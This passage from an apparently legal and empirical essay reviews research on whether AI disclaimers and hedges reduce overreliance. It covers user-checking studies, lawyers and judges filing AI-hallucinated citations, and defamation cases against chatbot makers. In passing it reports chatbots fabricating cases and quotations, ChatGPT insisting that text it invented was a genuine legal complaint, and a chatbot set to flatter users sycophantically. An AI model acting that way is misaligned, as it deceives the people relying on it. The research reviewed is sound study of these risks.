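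### When the chatbot voices the doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for another ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Participants could look up anything they liked.

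| Group | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% |

The improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, but the smaller one from impersonal hedges was not. Kim and colleagues came closer than most researchers to measuring doubt by asking how confident people were in each AI answer. In the first-person group, average confidence was 3.88 out of 5 for answers without a hedge and 3.44 for answers with one. In the impersonal group, it was 3.95 without a hedge and 3.65 with one.

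So the advantage of saying "I" is less clear than the overall scores suggest. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group. One possible explanation is that first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without any hedge, participants in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the impersonal group and in the group that saw no hedges at all. (These comparisons are exploratory.)

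Hedges did not come close to eliminating overreliance, since people still followed a wrong answer 48% of the time when it began with a first-person hedge. The researchers had added hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so a hedge gave no real information about which answers to doubt. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge also reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

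A chatbot that hedged more when it was more likely to be wrong should do better. Steyvers and colleagues reworded language models' explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model has some internal sign that it might be wrong. If its internal confidence in "thirty days" is high, the wording will be confident too.

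A chatbot can also give a general warning in its own words. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024) with 199 computer science students who used a chatbot tutor for an assignment. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to verify the information. The students answered the first question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help, which was often poor. Revising lowered marks by an average of 0.05 out of 1 for students who saw the reminders and 0.14 for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. The result is promising, but the students already distrusted chatbots, and the researchers thought the effect might wear off.

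Users also interpret hedges in ways that designers may not intend. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question well, but one thought it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a warning as legal self-protection has noticed and understood it, but has little reason to doubt that particular answer.

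### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to add warnings to medical answers much more often. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the AI is not a substitute for a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

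There is a small sign that this continued into 2026. Zhou and colleagues took their five health conversations from ChatGPT in January 2026, left the answers unedited, and report that the conversations contained no risk cues. Five answers are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers were not counting disclaimers.

The decline in medical disclaimers leaves users more dependent on the standing notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes". Users may not be less safe as a result, because a disclaimer in every medical answer can become as easy to ignore as the standing notice, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But a medical disclaimer mentions the subject and usually includes a recommended action, while the standing notice does neither. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study thought every example on the cards should have produced a warning to "CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR".

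### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some American states require a different kind of notice, which tells users that they are not communicating with a human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to give this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also give a reminder every three hours to users they know are minors.

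Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, doubt that such reminders protect people from a chatbot's influence. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The simplest version read, "This chatbot is AI, not human," and had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust in the chatbot and willingness to apologise. Most participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine.

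Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm their relationships. Both made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but neither measurably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. Their data on whether people thought they were in the right can't rule out a slightly larger effect from the stronger banners, so those banners may help a little. Flattery also differs from factual error because users can't look up whether an apology is due. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a notice about mistakes would also fail.

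The simple reminder gives the tenant no reason to doubt an answer about rent, but it could still keep a lonely or confused user from believing that they are talking to a person. An experiment on adults recruited to chat with an AI would not detect that benefit.

### The warnings that courts considered

In Walters, the Georgia court considered two kinds of warning. OpenAI's disclaimers were standing notices, and the experiments give little reason to assume that people who see them will disbelieve a particular answer. ChatGPT's notices about the link and the cutoff date were much more specific. They gave Riehl a reason to doubt the summary ChatGPT gave him, so the judge had a stronger basis for relying on them. But none of these experiments tested what people do when a chatbot takes back its own warning, as ChatGPT did.

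In Starbuck, Google wanted the judge to rely on standing notices that were not in evidence. Even if Google proves that readers saw the notices, it must still show why a general notice should have made readers doubt a specific accusation. The Munich overview contained no such notice. Google relied instead on what users know about AI in general and on the source links, which at most prompt users to check the answer.

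### What the law needs a warning to do

A company could reply that the experiments apply the wrong test. Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that a warning failed, because a warning can inform people and leave them free to take the risk. A patient who reads that a drug can cause headaches and takes it anyway has not misunderstood the leaflet. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may reasonably follow its soup recipe without checking it.

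This is a good reply where the legal test is only whether the company gave people a fair chance to know about a risk. A disclaimer of responsibility for careless advice, like the bank's in *Hedley Byrne*, lets the customer know who will bear the loss, and it need not make anybody doubt the advice to do that. A company that blames an injured user under comparative fault also doesn't have to show that warnings usually change behaviour, since it is arguing that this user had reason to take more care.

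The reply is much weaker in a dispute over whether a statement was defamatory, where a company needs the warning to change how a reasonable reader understands the accusation. A reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes and still believes that Walters embezzled money has received the information, but Walters's reputation has suffered anyway. Similarly, under the FTC's test, a notice does not correct an advertisement that claims accuracy if it leaves a significant minority of reasonable consumers misled.

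Product safety rules that put design before warnings require still more. If a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose, a warning makes the product safer only to the extent that it stops people from following that advice. The 1965 American approach instead lets the seller assume that users will heed an adequate warning. The experiments cast doubt on that assumption for "can make mistakes" notices, partly because these notices don't specify what users should do.

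When a company cites a warning as evidence that it was careful, as OpenAI did in Georgia, what it knew at the time matters. In 2023, OpenAI could reasonably have hoped that a general notice would make people cautious. A company that relies on the same notice now would have to explain why, given the contrary evidence from several experiments. It could also cheaply run its own experiment by showing different warnings to different users and comparing what they do.

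## Whether users check answers, and whether checking finds the errors

Few people follow the links that AI search tools list with their answers, even though the links seem to make checking easy. Chatbot disclaimers often tell users to check important information, and Google's lawyers argued in the Munich case that users can follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of their visits to those results pages.

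They also clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Summaries may discourage clicking, but these figures can't prove it, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type "facebook" want a link, so they are more likely to click than people who only want to know when the clocks change.

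The 1% figure measures clicks rather than checking. People can click a link without doubting the summary, or check the summary some other way, and many questions don't matter enough to check. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have originally seen a different page. It also collected no more than three links from each summary. But even if the true figure were several times higher, very few people would discover an error by opening the pages that a summary cites.

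### An experiment that logged the checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people much more encouragement to check. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants earned ten pence for each correct answer. They could question the chatbot further, open a Google search with a button, or go anywhere else on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

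Over the whole experiment, 28% of participants opened no outside page. On any single question, 36% to 38% opened none, so more than 60% opened at least one. That is far more checking than Pew Research Center's figures suggest, but the conditions were unusually favourable, because participants had a search button and knew that the researchers were recording which pages they visited. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

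Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. Participants visited more outside websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion also led them to reject correct answers.

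The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Even people who checked every answer mostly ran their own searches. A court therefore shouldn't treat a low click rate on sources as proof that nobody checks, and a company can't assume that people who check will use the links it supplies.

The experiment also comes closer than most to measuring how much people check separately from whether they catch errors. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason is that Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, the chatbot gave Venezuela as the answer to a question about plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page on the subject ranked Venezuela higher. A participant who looked it up could easily have become more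 confident in the wrong answer.

That makes the experiment a hard test of web searching, since an invented fact that appears nowhere else would probably be easier to detect. But the situation is realistic, because chatbots that search the web can pick up a common error from the same pages a user would check.

Knowledge of the technology seemed to help people judge what they found. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Those who felt more familiar with the subject were less accurate on those questions. Hardly anyone claimed expertise in the subject, and average familiarity was about 2 out of 7. A little knowledge may make a plausible wrong answer feel right, though an expert would presumably do better.

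### What people report about their checking

After the questions, Yazan and colleagues asked the 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. 115 described checking in some circumstances, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. The logs show much less case-by-case judgement, since 145 participants used ordinary websites either for every question or for none. The comparison is imperfect because someone who checked selectively might have used another AI tool. Still, whether people checked seems to have been mostly a matter of habit, though many described deciding case by case.

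Self-reports don't always exaggerate, however. More than twice as many people consulted ordinary websites on every question as claimed to check every answer.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% mentioned some form of verification. The others described judging an answer by its appearance, for example because it was illogical or too long, or had no sources. Of the verification comments, 70% described a separate check, such as consulting a textbook or running the code, and 30% described asking the same model again.

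These figures count comments, not students or occasions, so they don't show how often anyone checks. Students could also describe only the hallucinations they noticed. A false answer that made sense and came with sources would have passed the appearance-based checks they described, so they would have had no reason to mention it.

### Why a check can miss the error

Asking the same chatbot again is cheap, and it can expose a guess. One student observed that an answer that changes each time usually means the model is guessing. But a repeated answer is much weaker evidence than a changed one. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when someone asks again. If the tenant asks twice and gets "thirty days" both times, the chance that it is wrong is

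$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{repeated})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.95\times0.9}\approx0.086.$$

In this example, which uses invented rates, a matching second answer lowers the risk that the first was wrong from 10% to 8.6%, though the user may feel she has confirmed it. If the second answer differs, the risk rises to about 31%. So it makes sense to become suspicious when an answer changes, but only slightly more confident when it stays the same.

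Asking a different AI might work better, because it may not make the same mistake, but data from Yazan and colleagues give this only limited support. They recommend it because participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the original chatbot was right. Participants also did no better on the questions where they opened more AI pages than they usually did. The people who consult a second AI may simply be better at such questions.

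Links can make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources, whereas explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But a link may not support the claim beside it, as in the Munich case. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of the AI search engine Perplexity in which 34.7% of 1,826 citations led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. Opening such a link can alert users to a problem, but users who don't open it are falsely reassured.

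Searching the web to check a claim can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages.

More specific guidance may help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and others in which people found more of an AI's errors after reading a description of where it tended to fail. A tenant who knew that chatbots often confuse the laws of different states would know to check which state a page was about.

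Even a user who knows how to check has to decide what to check. According to an analysis cited by Yazan and colleagues, 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Looking up every claim could easily take longer than finding the answer without the chatbot.

### Lawyers and the duty to verify

Lawyers should be much better than ordinary users at checking chatbot answers. They know how to look up a case, they have heard many warnings about AI, and they risk a fine or worse if they file something false. They also have professional guidance on how much to check.

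In July 2024, the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states use as the basis for their own. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's capabilities and limitations reasonably well, though they need not become experts, and how much they verify its output should depend on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", as quoted in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024).

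The principle is sensible, since a lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments and rejects eight needs to check less than one who asks for a finished brief and files it. But applying it requires knowing how often a tool fails at the task and how easy its failures are to spot. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how easily users can detect the failures. A label saying that a tool is made for lawyers doesn't show that it is reliable, either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering, though newer versions may well do better.

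The opinion also lets lawyers take their own experience with a tool into account, and this can mislead them. Suppose a lawyer carefully checks 20 memos from a tool and finds no errors. If 14% of its memos contained an error, there would still be about a 5% chance of that happening:

$$(1-0.14)^{20}\approx0.05$$

So finding no errors in 20 memos doesn't rule out an error rate of one in seven, and it shows even less if the lawyer only skimmed them. Williams adds that a good record at summarising short documents may not carry over to drafting arguments from long ones, and that the models keep changing.

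The best-known failure came before this guidance. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief opposing an airline's attempt to end a passenger's injury claim, and the brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. To prove that the cases were real, they asked ChatGPT for the opinions and submitted the copies it generated.

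In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", or deliberately not confirming what one suspects. So in his view, they had reason to doubt the cases but didn't check them properly. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," as quoted in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

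Lawyers can no longer plausibly plead unfamiliarity with ChatGPT, as they could in 2023, but some still fail to check AI output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 personally.

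His opponents had pointed out which passages to doubt, so he didn't need to notice a warning or find them himself, but he still didn't compare the descriptions with the decisions. Other lawyers have also botched a correction. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

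The cases in *Leiske* were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the problem. Different errors need different checks:

| Error in a brief | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation |
| The quotation is false | Search the text of the decision |
| The brief misdescribes a real decision | Read the relevant part and understand it |
| The brief omits an important decision | Research the question again |

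Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. At one minute each, a lawyer could confirm in half an hour that they all exist. Reading enough of each decision to test how the brief describes it might take 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in total. These times are illustrative, but a lawyer who made only the first check could sincerely claim to have "checked the citations" and still file false statements about nearly all of the cases.

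### What 2,334 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves. The pattern looks similar in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which also includes suspected and disputed incidents. People without lawyers account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors, since that depends on how much each group files.

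Charlotin's total can't establish a rate of error either. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Roughly,

$$\text{recorded cases}=N\times f\times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $f$ is the share of them that contain fabricated material, and $d$ is the share of *those* that a court identifies and Charlotin finds. Nobody knows any of the three. If there had been a million AI-assisted filings and half of the bad ones had come to light, about 0.5% would have contained fabrications. If there had been 200,000 and only a tenth of the bad ones had come to light, the figure would be about 12%. The database is consistent with either.

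Even an exact value for $f$ wouldn't show how well lawyers check. If an AI invents something in 10% of drafts and lawyers miss a tenth of those inventions, 1% of filings are bad. The same is true if the AI invents something in 2% of drafts and lawyers miss half. When a lawyer finds a fake case and deletes it before filing, the case never appears in the database, so the database contains only failures of checking.

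Some evidence suggests that AI use is widespread. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, and complaints are only one type of filing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. If use is anywhere near that common, the 2,334 known cases over more than three years may be a small share of it. Charlotin similarly told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

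Charlotin's count has also been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but it would mean lawyers have fewer errors to find, without showing that they have become better at finding them. Some of the decline could also come from a change in the kind of error. If AI now invents fewer cases but still misdescribes real ones, the remaining errors will be harder for judges as well as lawyers to spot.

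Researchers can avoid this problem by checking everything in a defined collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for scientific papers, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journal checks had caught only a fraction of such errors. Auditing a random sample of court filings could provide the rate that is missing for lawyers, at least for citations to cases that don't exist. Measuring how often filings misdescribe real cases would take much longer, because someone would have to read the cases.

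### Judges who withdrew their own rulings

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) reports that it contained fabricated quotes, mischaracterised rulings and a reference to a case that apparently never existed. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had serious factual errors. Both judges later told the US Senate that members of their staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. That review might have caught the errors.

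Two withdrawn rulings are weak evidence of how often judges miss AI errors. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. As with lawyers, no record exists of the errors that judges or their clerks caught before publication.

Chatbot errors in court documents are more likely to be found than most others, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them. The tenant's landlord has no reason to look for an error in the answer she received, because if she believes that thirty days' notice is enough, he gets the higher rent a month early.

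## How often people accept wrong answers and take on the beliefs in them

If nobody else checks a chatbot's answer for errors, only the user can stop a wrong answer from doing harm. In experiments, users accepted anywhere from about 10% to more than 90% of wrong answers. Much of that variation seems to depend on how much participants already knew and whether anyone told them about earlier mistakes.

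### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

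In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

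The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes the many puzzles for which people never opened the chat. If having a chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, its wrong answers lowered the share of correct answers by about 27 percentage points when they opened it (14.3 divided by 0.528).

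Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments measure adoption better than scrutiny, because they count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, including anyone who thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing. Still, people can check a puzzle like the bat and ball in seconds. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20 instead of the $1.10 stated in the puzzle. Many participants apparently didn't do this kind of sum, or did it badly.

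Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though it was wrong about half the time. People who got more wrong answers from it were not measurably less confident. Those who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who did well on a short reasoning test followed them less often, so an average acceptance rate does not describe either group very well.

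### A deadline, then money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made them worse at solving puzzles. They didn't follow wrong advice measurably more often than people with unlimited time, but rejecting it helped them less. Across the three experiments, when people under a deadline asked for advice and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. When they rejected it, they still usually failed to give the right answer, partly because running out of time counted as a mistake.

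In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for everyone else. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious.

This is the study's best evidence that people can do better when they have a reason to. But even these participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a single puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so its results don't show which of them helped.

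### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who know they don't know something have a reason to look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether an AI's answer removes that reason. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

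In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with ready-made wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The remaining three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

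| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment reminder with every question (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
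| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. The effect was about as large when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI Overviews do above Google's search results.

Money helped a little. People asked for less advice and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no measurable weakening.

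Marcoccia and colleagues prefer the explanation that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. A simpler explanation is that people believed the AI's answers were right. With these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first experiment with money at stake, people with AI reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they meant it, answering was the sensible choice. On these figures, they would have lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without AI, but their mistake was being too confident, not choosing to answer given that confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate trust in the AI from a lower threshold for answering.

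They also chose the questions to make the AI fail. Three newer models all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who are used to getting good answers from chatbots had little reason to expect a run of failures, and nobody has yet tested whether they would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right. But the result casts doubt on the idea that a disclaimer prompts people to check. The tenant thinks she knows the notice period after reading "thirty days", whereas without a chatbot she might have realised that she didn't know it and phoned the council.

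### How well confidence follows accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely language models' answers were to be right, and the estimates were badly calibrated. For multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, people's confidence in an answer differed from its actual chance of being right by about 29 percentage points on average. Most of the error was overconfidence.

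People were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. They scored about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

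The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, a long one had about 115 words, a short one had 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. They apparently mistook length for a sign of accuracy.

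The models are old, and newer ones are right more often. But newer models can still give a long explanation for a wrong answer, so the problem with length remains. The tenant's chatbot gave her one sentence. If it had added three paragraphs on the history of notice periods, she would probably have been more confident in "thirty days" but no better able to tell that it was wrong.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and AI had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. However, they were responding to somebody else's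 symptoms, and a person in pain might be more careful or more desperate.

People do better in some studies. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers rated the accuracy of chatbots' answers. They typically mistook between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers for right ones, and rejected or doubted the rest. One of the researchers, Hernández-Orallo, still concluded that people cannot supervise these models. The 10% to 40% range is well below the 80% in the puzzle experiment, and one likely reason is that the volunteers' only task was to judge accuracy, while someone who asks a chatbot about her rent is looking for an answer.

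### What people learn from a chatbot's mistakes

The Georgia court in Walters relied partly on the fact that Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people trust a chatbot less after it fails, and found that this depended on whether they found out about the failure.

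Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to make things up. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

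The table gives the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the right answers along the way | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

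People who learned the right answers adjusted how readily they followed the chatbot, but those who didn't followed it about as readily after four wrong answers as after four right ones. The difference between the two rates, 38% and 48%, is small enough to be chance. All of them had read the experimenters' warning that "The advisor may not always be correct", which is close to an ordinary disclaimer.

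The 48% in the bottom row is more worrying than the 61%. With two choices, people who are very unsure may switch without any persuasion, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have done so. For questions people were sure about, the corresponding figure is about 3%. The students in the bottom row were 95% confident in a right answer, yet nearly half gave it up after using a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

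On these results, the Georgia court's inference is reasonable for someone like Riehl. He had found out about earlier fabrications and knew a good deal about the foundation and Walters, so he is closest to the group that switched 21% of the time, a rate low enough that the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The event organiser who has only used the chatbot for travel plans is nearer to the people who were unsure and never learned about any mistakes, about nine in ten of whom switched.

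In everyday life, people seldom get the kind of feedback that helped these students. The tenant may not learn for months, if ever, that the notice period was sixty days. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as much.

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students. Also, a model instructed to deceive probably argues harder for a wrong answer than one that gives it by accident. But ordinary chatbots also defend their errors, as ChatGPT did when it told Riehl that the text it had made up was a "genuine legal complaint".

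### Right answers that people reject

Acceptance rates for wrong answers leave out the people who ignore good advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Without a deadline, these people got 51.5% of the puzzles right. People who used it more often got 80.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong.

Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, frequent users averaged about 50%, and avoiding it cost nothing. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, frequent users would have got about 77% right:

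$$0.95\times80.0+0.05\times20.4\approx77$$

The people who avoided it would have stayed at about 51.5%. So an experiment in which the chatbot is wrong half the time can make a useful habit look pointless. This matters when a court asks whether a user was careless. It may be reasonable to accept a usually accurate chatbot's answers without checking each one, at least when a mistake would do little harm, even though anyone who does so will accept nearly all of its errors.

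Rejecting a model's answer can also make people less accurate. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants answering multiple-choice questions agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model did worse than usual on the answers they rejected, so they had some sense of which ones were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to improve on them. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, participants became better at spotting errors, but their own answers didn't improve.

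*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by asking 577 American adults to bid for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They could then bid for a chance to use it themselves, and they earned 50 cents for a successful diagram.

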